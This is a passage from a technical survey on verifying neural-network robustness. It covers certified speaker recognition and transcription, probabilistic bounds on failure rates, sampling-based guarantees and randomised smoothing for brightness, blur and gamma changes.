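Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certified systems that identify a person by voice. The network turns a recording into a vector of length 1, and the system chooses the enrolled speaker whose average vector is closest. Korzh and colleagues average the network's output over up to 100,000 noisy copies. If g is this average, c₁ the nearest speaker's vector and c₂ the second nearest, the certified radius is

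R = σ·Φ⁻¹(φ), where φ = ½ + g·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂).

The experiments used 1,118 enrolled speakers from VoxCeleb, a large collection of recorded voices, and three-second clips with σ = 0.01. Even if the noise left the vector exactly at c₁, with c₂ at right angles to it, φ would be 0.854 and R about 0.0105. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, a perturbation of that size gives an SNR of 66 dB.

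The statistical confidence is weaker than it looks. By the paper's formula, the probability of an incorrect certificate is at most 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where K is the number of enrolled speakers and α is the error allowed in each statistical estimate. With the default α of 0.001 and 1,118 speakers, this limit is 67%. The true error rate is probably much lower because the estimates are conservative, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. An α of one in a million would reduce the limit to about 0.1%. It would probably change the results little, since varying α between 0.01 and 0.0001 hardly affected them.

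Each certificate covers only disturbances added to one recording, so another recording of the same person needs its own certificate. The method has to compare the two closest enrolled speakers, so it does not cover speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

### What remains untested by proof

| Change | Strongest result in these studies |
|---|---|
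| Independent change to every sample | Worst-case proofs for single words |
| Any added disturbance up to a given size | Statistical guarantees for single words, environmental sounds and speakers |
| Gain, recorded noise, reverberation and band limiting | Tests only |

Engineers most often expect the changes in the last row in use, and robustness to some of them should be easier to prove than robustness across the ball. If n is a fixed recording of a lorry, x + α·n is linear in α, so a prepended layer can compute it and PROVER can merge that layer with its first matrix. Reverberation could be modelled in the same way as Brückner and Lomuscio's blur, by interpolating linearly between no echo and a measured room response. Such a proof would hold only for that lorry recording or that room, but it would cover noise loud enough for people to hear.

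### Transcriptions

For a network that recognises 35 words, a verifier has to show that one score stays above 34 others. Transcription is harder to verify because it has no fixed list of alternatives. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, and several may be acceptable, such as "ten" and "10". Recordings of different lengths are less of a problem. PROVER already handles them, and *NNV3* (2026), which describes a general verification tool, cites a method by Pal, Lopez and Johnson for time series of variable length.

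Some recognisers, including DeepSpeech2, choose a letter or a blank for each output frame, then merge repeated letters and drop the blanks. For these, one fixed requirement is that no frame's choice changes, which guarantees the same transcription. With 50 output frames a second and 29 symbols, a ten-second recording would need 14,000 margins. The requirement is also too strict, because a letter that starts one frame later often produces the same text. Recognisers that generate each word from the previous ones are harder still to verify, since one changed word alters the input to every later step.

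Limiting the word error rate allows harmless differences, but it does not distinguish them from serious ones. If the correct text is "do not land on runway two", then "do land on runway two" has an error rate of 17%. The harmless "do not land on the runway too" has a rate of 33%.

Smoothing has the same difficulty. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcriptions, so there was no majority to return. They instead voted on each word with ROVER, a method that aligns the transcriptions in time. With 16 copies and some training on noisy speech, DeepSpeech2's error rate under the weaker noise fell from 27% to 9%. An attack needed a disturbance at 14 dB to make it output a sentence of the attacker's choice, compared with 27 dB for the undefended system.

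Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee in terms of the word error rate. If a single noisy run stays below an error rate k with probability p > 0.5, then after any disturbance smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), a single run is still more likely than not to stay below k. The guarantee does not cover the result of the vote. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, this limit corresponds to an SNR of 70 dB for a ten-second recording with an RMS level of 0.1. They did not compute such certificates for their recognisers because each one would have required thousands of runs.

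## Proving bounds on the failure probability

Random sampling can show that errors are rare, but with a small chance that this conclusion is wrong. If engineers can write the perturbation distribution as a formula, a verifier can remove that chance by calculating guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. An upper bound below δ proves the probabilistic requirement, and a lower bound above δ refutes it. If δ lies between the bounds, the verifier has to tighten them.

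Calculating the exact probability is usually infeasible. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Answering a worst-case query only requires determining whether one solution exists.

### Linear bounds on a noisy image

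The cheapest method reuses the linear bounds from worst-case verification. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from a linear function a·x + c that stays below the margin for every image in a pixel ball of radius ε. Wherever this function is positive, so is the margin. The network therefore fails no more often than the linear function drops to zero or below. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C around a clean image x₀, this leads back to the formula for linear classifiers:

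failure probability ≤ Φ(−μ/s), where μ = a·x₀ + c and s² = aᵀCa.

A linear function that stays above the margin gives a lower bound in the same way. The method treats one wrong class at a time, so an engineer has to add up the upper bounds for all the wrong classes.

For the two-pixel network and a ball of radius 0.1, the linear lower bound on the margin is 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.45, which equals 0.35 at the clean picture. Under independent noise with σ = 0.033, s is 0.097 and the formula gives a failure probability of 0.016%.

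However, the linear bound holds only inside the ball, and Gaussian noise can leave it. Weng and colleagues limit σ to a third of the radius, so each pixel stays inside 99.7% of the time. With two pixels, the noise leaves the ball in 0.54% of draws, and any of those draws could cause an error, so the guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.56%. With the 784 independent pixels of a handwritten digit, only 12% of draws stay inside the ball, and with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, only one in 4,000 does. The paper writes its formula with an approximation sign, and at that noise level the formula guarantees very little. To keep all but 1 in 20,000 draws inside a digit's ball, the radius would have to be about 5.4σ, and the linear bounds get looser as the ball grows.

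The paper's main improvements avoid this problem because they are for noise that always stays within the ball. If the pixel errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, and μ is positive, then by Hoeffding's inequality the failure probability is at most exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)). The table shows the largest ε that Weng and colleagues could certify for several ReLU networks, averaged over ten images.

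| Network | For every perturbation | For 99.99% of draws | For 5% of draws | Gain at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 0.0531 | 78.9% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 | 76.1% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the gains as up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. The second figure comes from a network with arctangent activations, and the gain for the ReLU network of the same size is more than twice as large.

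These gains are still small compared with what randomness allows. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 1 or −1, the same inequality permits an ε 13 times the worst-case limit. Deep networks gain less because the linear function must stay below the margin for every image in the ball, including those that random noise would never produce. Because of this requirement, accepting errors in 95% of draws hardly enlarges the ball that the method can certify, as the column for 5% shows.

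### Adding up the pieces

Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem, as in worst-case verification, and weights each piece by its probability. Take the classifier that labels an image correctly at every brightness shift from −0.3 to 0.3 except those between 0.28 and 0.30. A verifier that isn't given the location of these errors cuts the range into five equal pieces and bounds the margin on each. If the lower bound is positive, the piece is safe. If the upper bound is negative, every shift in the piece causes an error. The verifier then cuts each remaining piece into five. For simplicity, suppose it identifies every piece on which the classifier is always right or always wrong.

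| Round | Safe | Wrong | Undecided | Failure probability, uniform | Failure probability, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 to 0.18 | none | 0.18 to 0.3 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 3.5% |
| 2 | −0.3 to 0.276 | none | 0.276 to 0.3 | 0 to 4% | 0 to 0.154% |
| 3 | −0.3 to 0.276 | 0.2808 to 0.3 | 0.276 to 0.2808 | 3.2 to 4% | 0.115 to 0.154% |

The lower bound is the total probability of the wrong pieces, and the upper bound adds the probability of the undecided ones. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is cut off at the ends of the range. With δ set to 1%, the second round proves the requirement for this distribution, before the verifier has found any errors. The third round refutes the requirement for the uniform distribution.

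Both columns come from the same pieces with different weights, so an engineer can try another distribution without analysing the network again. Among cut-off normal distributions with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.15, the widest has the highest upper bound. After three rounds that bound is just too high, at 1.06%, but a fourth round lowers it to 0.87%, which proves the requirement for the whole set. The pieces also bound the failure rate under particular conditions. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.1, between 24% and 32% of shifts above 0.25 cause an error.

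The verifier of Boetius and colleagues cuts pieces in half instead of into fifths. It always works on the undecided pieces with the highest probability and handles many of them at once on a graphics processor. When there are several parameters, it uses quick interval bounds to estimate which one is most useful to cut. Periodically, it cuts the longest side instead, so that no parameter goes uncut indefinitely. It cuts an unbounded parameter at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail is too improbable to matter.

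The method needs a distribution with a formula for the probability of a box. Independent normal variables, mixtures of them and many other distributions qualify. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues prepend a linear layer that turns independent noise into correlated noise. They prove that the bounds converge and that the verifier eventually reaches an answer, unless the failure probability is exactly δ or the margin is exactly zero with positive probability. A slightly stricter requirement removes both exceptions. The proof does not cover rounding errors.

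They report a mean time of 21 seconds on a test of ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. SpaceScanner, an earlier probabilistic verifier, took 33 minutes.

### Cutting along the boundary

Halving a box wastes effort when the boundary between right and wrong answers runs close to one side. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead use samples to choose the cuts. They run the network on random inputs from an undecided box, keep mainly those close to the boundary, and fit a regression tree, whose cuts separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones and divide the box into smaller boxes. They then use CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, to try to prove each smaller box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so a poor sample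 can waste time but cannot make the bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with 5 inputs and 300 neurons each, the method took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between its bounds. ProbStar, a tool that works only with ReLU networks, took 145 to 747 seconds and left a gap of 4.6 to 12 points. Li and colleagues also ran a basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side, and it reached the two-hour time limit on all nine networks. The 21 seconds reported above came from a different test and from the full verifier, which chooses its cuts better.

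The gaps remain wide because the method stops refining a box once its probability falls below 1 in 100,000. On one of the networks, the gap is 6.75 percentage points, which means at least 6,750 such boxes. Combining the two tools narrows the gap somewhat, because the failure probability must lie within both intervals. For that network, Li and colleagues' interval is 0.8% to 7.6% and ProbStar's is 2.0% to 10.7%, so the combined interval is 2.0% to 7.6%.

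The results are already much weaker with nine inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with only 100 neurons, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points. A 65-point gap is of little use in deciding whether to trust the controller.

### Thousands of noisy pixels

As in worst-case verification, splitting the parameter range suits a few lighting parameters but not sensor noise. A single brightness range can be split into 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of the 16 coefficients of a bias field gives 65,536 pieces, and halving the range of each pixel in a runway image gives 2¹⁰²⁴. A verifier can often skip most of these splits when only a few parameters matter, but the effect of noise is spread over all the pixels.

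The linear classifier with 3,072 weights fails only about once in 10,000 draws under uniform noise of up to 0.084 per pixel value, but over the whole ball the noise can change its margin of 10 by up to 258 in either direction. A typical box becomes provable only once cuts have reduced this maximum change to about 10. That takes about 14,600 successive halvings, which leave a box containing 1 part in 2¹⁴⁶⁰⁰ of the probability. For Gaussian noise, the formula with Φ gives the same classifier's exact failure probability in one step, because it uses the distribution of the weighted sum without narrowing down the individual pixel values.

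### Splitting on neuron signs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) keeps the formula's advantage by splitting on neurons instead of pixels. Each split separates the noise values that make a ReLU's input negative from those that don't.

The two-pixel network has two ReLUs, so their inputs have four combinations of signs. Within each combination, the margin is a linear function of the pixels, so straight lines enclose the region where the network fails. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is added to each pixel of the picture (0.6, 0.4). Errors occur only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Errors with x₁ < x₂ have a probability of 2.8%, and those with x₁ ≥ x₂ have a probability of 2.6%, so the failure probability is 5.4%. A verifier that cuts the pixel ranges into boxes can approach this probability but never reach it, because part of the boundary runs diagonally.

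A larger network has too many combinations to list, so the verifier begins with linear bounds for the whole network and fixes the sign of one neuron at a time. At each step, it splits the branch with the largest gap between its probability bounds. Once a branch has no uncertain neurons left, the network is linear there and the gap disappears. Because the number of neurons is finite, the method always finishes for ReLU networks if it can calculate the probabilities exactly. It may need exponentially many branches to do so.

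BaB-prob was tested with two rules for choosing the next neuron to split. Working through the layers in order did better on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, a rule borrowed from worst-case verification usually did better, sometimes with a hundredth of the splits. The table gives the share of queries that each method settled within two minutes. BaB-prob's figures use the better of its two rules. The first three tasks and the last come from the 2025 competition.

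| Task | Inputs | Weng and colleagues | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

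Splitting the inputs was clearly faster on ACAS Xu, taking 15 seconds on average while BaB-prob took more than a minute. On images, splitting the neurons works much better. BaB-prob also did slightly better on a set of control tasks with two to five inputs, so the number of inputs doesn't always determine which method is better. The comparison may be unfair to the verifier of Boetius and colleagues, which relies on processing many pieces at once but ran here with batches of at most eight.

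The queries were easy by the standards of real cameras. The network had to be right in only 95% of draws, and on the digits and CIFAR-10 photographs the test covered just one randomly chosen wrong class. The noise on the digits was also faint. Wang and Tsiotras chose it so that 99.7% of draws fell within a ball of radius 0.02. That means a standard deviation between 0.0007 and 0.004 per pixel, depending on the shape of the ball, compared with 0.047 at mid-grey for the Samsung phone sensor.

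### Ellipsoids and sets of distributions

Semidefinite methods turn the probabilistic question into a worst-case one. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) choose an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability p and try to prove that the network is correct for every input inside it. If they succeed, the failure probability is at most 1 − p. They describe each ReLU by quadratic constraints, since y = ReLU(v) holds exactly when y ≥ v, y ≥ 0 and y² = vy. They then use a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, to search for a weighted combination of these constraints that completes the proof. The method gives only an upper bound on the failure probability, so it cannot prove that a network violates a requirement.

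The ellipsoid also makes the proof conservative, because it extends as far in the most harmful direction as in every other. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights and Gaussian noise, a 99.99% ellipsoid extends 58 standard deviations in every direction, so the proof covers noise only a sixteenth as strong as the exact formula allows. An engineer who knows only the mean and covariance of the noise can use Chebyshev's inequality. The guarantee then holds for every distribution with that mean and covariance, but the ellipsoid becomes 95 times as wide. The method also ran out of memory on every digit and CIFAR-10 network when Wang and Tsiotras tried it.

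Berrada and colleagues cover a set of distributions more directly. They assign a function λ to the values at each layer. At the output, λ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so its mean is the failure probability. This mean equals the mean of the input layer's λ plus the average changes in λ from each layer to the next. Replacing each average change with the largest possible change gives an upper bound for any choice of functions, and an optimiser searches for the functions that minimise it. In this bound, only the mean of the input layer's λ depends on the input distribution, so the verifier can maximise that mean over the whole set. If the input layer's λ is linear, the bound depends only on the mean of the noise, but an exponential function can also account for how quickly large noise values become rare. With no restriction on the functions, the bound could be exact, but finding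 them would be as hard as the original problem.

### Samples inside a proof

BaB-prob's theoretical guarantee is stronger than the one achieved in its experiments. For each branch, the method uses the probability that the noise falls in a region with many slanted sides, which is slow to calculate in thousands of dimensions, even for Gaussian noise. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. By their calculation, more than 99.5% of the settled queries have a confidence above 99.99%, and they count the rest as settled too. These confidence values are approximate because the formula requires the true branch probabilities, for which they substitute their estimates.

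These errors hardly matter for a requirement of 95% correct answers, but they would matter for the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in *MTBF Model for AVs*. Even if none of 100,000 samples fails, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 11,000 at the same level of confidence. The experiments also cut off the Gaussian noise at the ball that contains 99.7% of draws. A guarantee for the full distribution would have to add the missing 0.3%, which is 300 times the rate of 1 in 100,000, to the failure probability.

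PT-LiRPA, a method from 2025, uses samples at an earlier stage and for worst-case queries. Linear bound propagation needs a range for the input of every hidden neuron, and guaranteed ranges are often much too wide. PT-LiRPA estimates narrower ranges by running the network on random inputs, which tightens the final bounds. But a rare input may push a neuron outside its estimated range, and the linear bounds may then be wrong for that input. The resulting "proof" holds only with a stated confidence, even though the requirement itself involves no probability. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound".

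## Estimates and guarantees from random samples

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw random values of θ, run the network on each perturbed image and count the errors. This method works for a network of any size and any perturbation an engineer can program, including clipping and JPEG compression, but its conclusions hold only with a stated confidence.

### Counting failures

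A network with failure probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n independent draws, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. A network with a failure probability above 3/n would therefore make no errors less than 5% of the time, so an error-free run gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n.

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs without an error, 95% confidence | Runs without an error, 99.9% confidence |
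|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 691,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra samples, but establishing a lower failure probability takes many. A single error in the n draws raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The last row matters in aviation, where regulators want the most serious failures to have a probability of at most one in a billion per operating hour (Levy and Katz, 2021, *RoMA*).

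The 5% applies to each test. If an engineer tests 1,000 images and the network's failure probability on each is just above the limit, about 50 will still pass.

### Stopping early

The 3/n rule assumes that the engineer chooses n in advance. An engineer who checks the result after every draw and stops when it looks good has a higher chance of a false pass. If they compute an ordinary 95% interval after each draw and keep drawing for long enough, they will almost certainly see an interval that excludes the true value.

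Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a wider interval that stays valid however often the engineer looks. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed share of correct answers never differs from the true probability by more than

ε(n) = √[(0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / n],

for any number of draws n. Their tool draws perturbations in batches. It certifies the image once the whole interval lies above 1 − δ, rejects it once the whole interval lies below, and gives up at a fixed maximum number of draws. Clear cases therefore finish early.

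The interval is inefficient when failures are rare, because its width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With δ = 5% and 99.99% confidence, PRoA needs about 3,800 draws to certify an image on which the network never fails, whereas 180 are enough if n is fixed in advance. With δ at one in a million, PRoA would need about ten trillion draws, compared with about nine million for a fixed n.

PRoA also counts some correct answers as failures. It compares the softmax probabilities before and after the perturbation, and requires that none of them change by as much as half the original gap between the top two classes. If the top two probabilities go from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.75 and 0.25, the network has become more confident in the same answer. But each has changed by 0.15, which is more than 0.10, half the original gap, so the draw counts as a failure. The certificates are still valid, but the tool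 rejects some images that meet the requirement.

Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet18 on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 with δ = 5%. In the table, an image is a success for the grid search only if the search found no error at any point on a grid of parameter values. The certificates have 99.99% confidence.

| Change | Range | No error in grid search | Certified | Accuracy under random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
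| Brightness and contrast | ±30% each | 72.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Translation | up to 30% of the image width | 62.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| Rotation | ±35° | 26.9% | 32.0% | 76.8% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 9 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 18.1% |

For brightness and contrast, at least 11% of the images received a certificate even though the grid search found an error on them, because those errors are rare enough to fall within the 5% tolerance. For rotation, by contrast, average accuracy was 77% but only 32% of images received a certificate, so the errors must be spread over many images. Zhang and colleagues give the parameter ranges but not the distribution they sampled from within those ranges, although every certified probability depends on it.

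They also compared four other networks on 500 ImageNet photographs each. MobileNet, the smallest and the least accurate on clean images, was certified on 62% of images under brightness and contrast changes, while a much larger vision transformer was certified on only 34%. Under blur, the transformer was certified on 30% and MobileNet on 8%. PRoA's strict counting rule may explain part of these differences, because it penalises networks whose probabilities change a lot even when their answers stay the same.

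For brightness and contrast, the transformer took almost 10,000 runs and 71 seconds per image on average. At that speed, three million runs would take about six hours for one image.

### Averages over images

Testing each image separately leads to awkward claims, such as "84% of images have a failure probability below 5%, with 99.99% confidence in each case". In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) propose directly measuring the average probability of a correct answer. They call this tower robustness, after the tower law of probability, which lets one average over the perturbations of each image first and then over images. Their perturbations lie within a ball around each image in pixel space, but the argument applies equally to changes in brightness.

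If every draw uses a new image, each result is a single success or failure, and the 3/n rule applies without a tolerance for individual images. The bound then depends on the number of images. Ten thousand images without an error show that the average failure probability is below 0.03%. Perturbing each image a thousand times does not lower the bound, because 3 in every 10,000 images might fail under every perturbation and be missing from the test set.

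Mu and Lim also derive bounds that loosely connect this average with the share of images that pass individual tests. Suppose that 90% of images have a failure probability of at most 1%, ignoring sampling error. The network's average accuracy could be as low as 89.1% if it always fails on the other 10%, or as high as 99.9% if it fails on them only slightly more than 1% of the time. A network can therefore have fewer certified images than another and still make fewer errors.

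### Failures too rare to count

When failures are too rare to observe directly, an engineer can look at how close the network comes to failing. Webb and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multi-level splitting, which breaks one very small probability into several moderate ones:

1. Draw 1,000 values of θ and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 100 values with the lowest margins and make ten copies of each.
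3. Move every copy by small random steps that preserve the perturbation distribution, but reject any step that takes the margin back above the level of step 2.
4. Again keep the lowest tenth, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten, so if the level reaches zero after six rounds, the failure probability is about one in a million. With ten steps per copy, this takes about 51,000 runs, whereas plain sampling needs three million to rule out a failure probability that high. The method relies on margins shrinking towards the failures. If the network fails only in a small region surrounded by large margins, the copies may gather elsewhere and the estimate will be too low. Splitting works just as well when θ is a brightness shift or a blur radius, although Zhang and colleagues object that work of this kind concentrates on independent changes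 to pixels.

#### Extrapolating from a normal distribution

RoMA needs only a few hundred draws. For each draw, Levy and Katz record the highest softmax probability the network gives any wrong class. They count the draw as a failure only if this probability exceeds a threshold such as 60%, reasoning that a system should warn its operator when confidence is lower. They then fit a normal distribution to the recorded values and calculate how much of it lies above the threshold.

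In one example, the values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gave a failure probability of about 4%.

Levy and Katz found normally distributed values for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. For the others, they apply a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value v with (v^λ − 1)/λ, and choose λ to make the result as close to normal as possible. They then check whether the fit is acceptable with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. In their second example, λ is 0.534, the threshold lies 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, and the resulting failure probability is about 1 in 10,000.

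RoMA assumes the shape of the tail instead of observing it, although Levy and Katz describe its results as "rigorous robustness guarantees". Suppose that one draw in 1,000 lands in a separate region where the network fails. A sample of 500 draws has a 61% chance of missing that region. The sampled values may then fit a normal distribution, and RoMA might report a failure probability of one in 10,000 or even one in a billion. The normality test offers little protection because departures from normality are harder to detect in small samples, so an engineer who draws fewer samples is more likely to pass the test and extrapolate.

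Even if the distribution is exactly normal, an estimate of 3.71 from 500 draws could reflect a true value anywhere from about 3.5 to 4.0. The failure probability could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 3,700. RoMA may be useful for comparing networks or finding weak classes, but it cannot show that a network meets a limit on failure probability far below what the samples cover.

### Noise inside the classifier

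Randomised smoothing, which was also used to produce the certificates for sound, makes random noise part of the classifier, which returns the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The noise distribution therefore need not match real perturbations, whereas in the methods above the distribution describes the perturbations the camera will encounter.

For brightness, the smoothed classifier adds a random shift b to the whole image, runs the base network, and repeats. Let b be normal with mean zero and σ = 0.3, and suppose the base network answers "aircraft" with probability 0.99. The guarantee follows in four steps:

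1. Let A be the set of all shifts at which the base network answers "aircraft". The noise falls in A with probability 0.99.
2. Now the light changes, and the camera delivers the image already shifted by s > 0. The classifier adds its own noise to this, so the total shift is s + b, which is normal with mean s and the same σ.
3. Nobody knows what A looks like, so assume the worst. Moving the bell curve to the right does the most damage if A contains only the smaller shifts, up to some cut-off. For A to have probability 0.99 originally, the cut-off must be at σ·Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.70.
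4. After the change of light, the probability of "aircraft" is therefore at least Φ((0.70 − s)/0.3). This stays above one half for every s below 0.70, so "aircraft" keeps its majority.

The same argument, with the direction reversed, applies to darker images. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) prove the general version: if the top class has probability at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂, the answer stays the same for all shifts up to (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). With several parameters, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the combined change.

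An engineer has to estimate the 0.99 probability from samples. By the table above, 688 draws that all give the same answer are enough at 99.9% confidence. More draws extend the certified range only slowly. If all the answers agree, 10,000 draws certify shifts up to 3.2σ and 100,000 draws certify shifts up to 3.8σ.

More noise extends the range only as long as the base network can still classify the noisy images reliably. At σ = 0.3, certifying a shift of 0.4 requires a top-class probability of at least 0.91. Engineers therefore train the base network on images with the same kind of noise.

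### Where clipping breaks the argument

Step 2 requires that a brightness shift of s followed by a shift of b give the same picture as a single shift of s + b. This holds for the formula x + b, but not for a real camera, which caps pixel values at 1. A pixel at 0.9 that brightens by 0.3 is stored as 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.9.

The engineer can avoid clipping inside the classifier by letting the base network accept values below 0 or above 1, but the camera can still clip the image. For the three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), nothing is clipped as long as the shift stays between −0.2 and 0.1. The certificate is valid for the stored picture only within those limits, because shifts outside them produce pictures that no camera could record. The usable range is therefore less than a quarter as wide as the nominal range of ±0.70.

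Rounding and interpolation cause similar errors. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees does not give quite the same result as rotating it once by 30 degrees, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Fischer and colleagues bound the size of this error and add a second layer of smoothing, with independent noise on every pixel, so that errors up to that size do not change the answer. Clipping errors are usually too large for this approach. In one set of tests in *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) combined rotation or scaling with brightness changes and an extra pixel error of Euclidean length 0.05. Clipping a single pixel value by more than 0.05 exceeds that limit.

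Whether shifts add up also determines when an engineer can use the certificate. In operation, the system receives only the changed picture. If shifts add up, a certificate for shifts of up to 0.70 around the changed picture also covers the clean picture, as long as the light changed by less than that. The system can then check for each image whether the light could have altered its output. Once the camera has clipped some pixels, no brightness shift can restore the clean picture, so the certificate does not cover it.

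### Transformations that combine

In TSS, Li and colleagues classify a perturbation as resolvable if applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with a different parameter. Brightness shifts are the easiest case because their parameters add up. Gaussian blur is almost as simple because its squared radii add up, so blurring with a squared radius of 4 and then 5 is the same as blurring once with 9.

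A combined change of contrast and brightness is resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write it as eᵏ(x + b). Applying it with k₁ and b₁ and then with k₂ and b₂ is the same as applying it once with k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e⁻ᵏ¹b₂. Because the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift, the proof needs an extra step to account for the different amount of brightness noise.

Blur cannot be negative, so TSS adds blur whose squared radius follows an exponential distribution, with mean m. If the camera's own blur has squared radius α, it shifts the whole distribution up by α. Let p be the probability of the top class before the shift. In the worst case, the base network is right at all the low values that the distribution no longer reaches, and its errors lie among the higher values, which become more likely by a factor of e^(α/m). The probability of error then rises from 1 − p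 to at most e^(α/m)(1 − p), which stays below one half as long as α < m·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). At p = 0.99 this limit is 3.9 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 2.3 times for normally distributed noise.

Rotation and scaling fail the test because they involve interpolation. TSS therefore uses pixel noise to certify many closely spaced angles or scales, and bounds the difference between neighbouring images. Durand and colleagues take a similar approach to camera movement.

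The ImageNet results use 500 test photographs, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for harmful parameters.

| Change | Range | Certified and correct | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
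| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast | up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20%, ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

For brightness and blur alone, the certified share is within about a percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so better proofs could hardly raise it. The ordinary network's accuracy falls from 74.4% on clean images to 18.4% under brightness changes. But it was trained only on clean images, while the smoothed classifier's base network was trained on perturbed ones, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from smoothing and how much from training.

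The clipping problem also applies to the brightness figure. A shift of 0.4 takes every pixel above 0.6 past the maximum a camera can store, and the formula eᵏ(x + b) does not clip. Averaging pixels never takes them out of range, so the 51.6% for blur is more convincing, even though it is lower.

#### Gamma correction

Applying gamma correction with γ₁ and then γ₂ raises a pixel value x to the power γ₁γ₂. The logarithms of the parameters therefore add, so the brightness formula applies to ln γ. With normal noise of σ = 0.3 on ln γ and a top-class probability of 0.99, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every γ from 0.50 to 2.01.

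Gamma correction also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so it avoids clipping, but rounding can still lose detail in dark areas. With γ = 2, an 8-bit value of 10 becomes 0.39, which the camera stores as 0, and no later correction can restore the original value. Muravev and Petiushko (2021) studied smoothing over gamma and contrast. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2021 work accounted for the conversion to 8 bits and gave different limits for increases and decreases of the parameter.

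### Following the probability along a path

Korzh and colleagues use one numerical procedure for all resolvable perturbations instead of a separate proof for each combination. They bound how quickly the smoothed classifier's top-class probability can fall as the perturbation grows, then add up the possible drops along a path from the clean image to the perturbed one. If the probability is still above one half after subtracting these drops, no perturbation on the path changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

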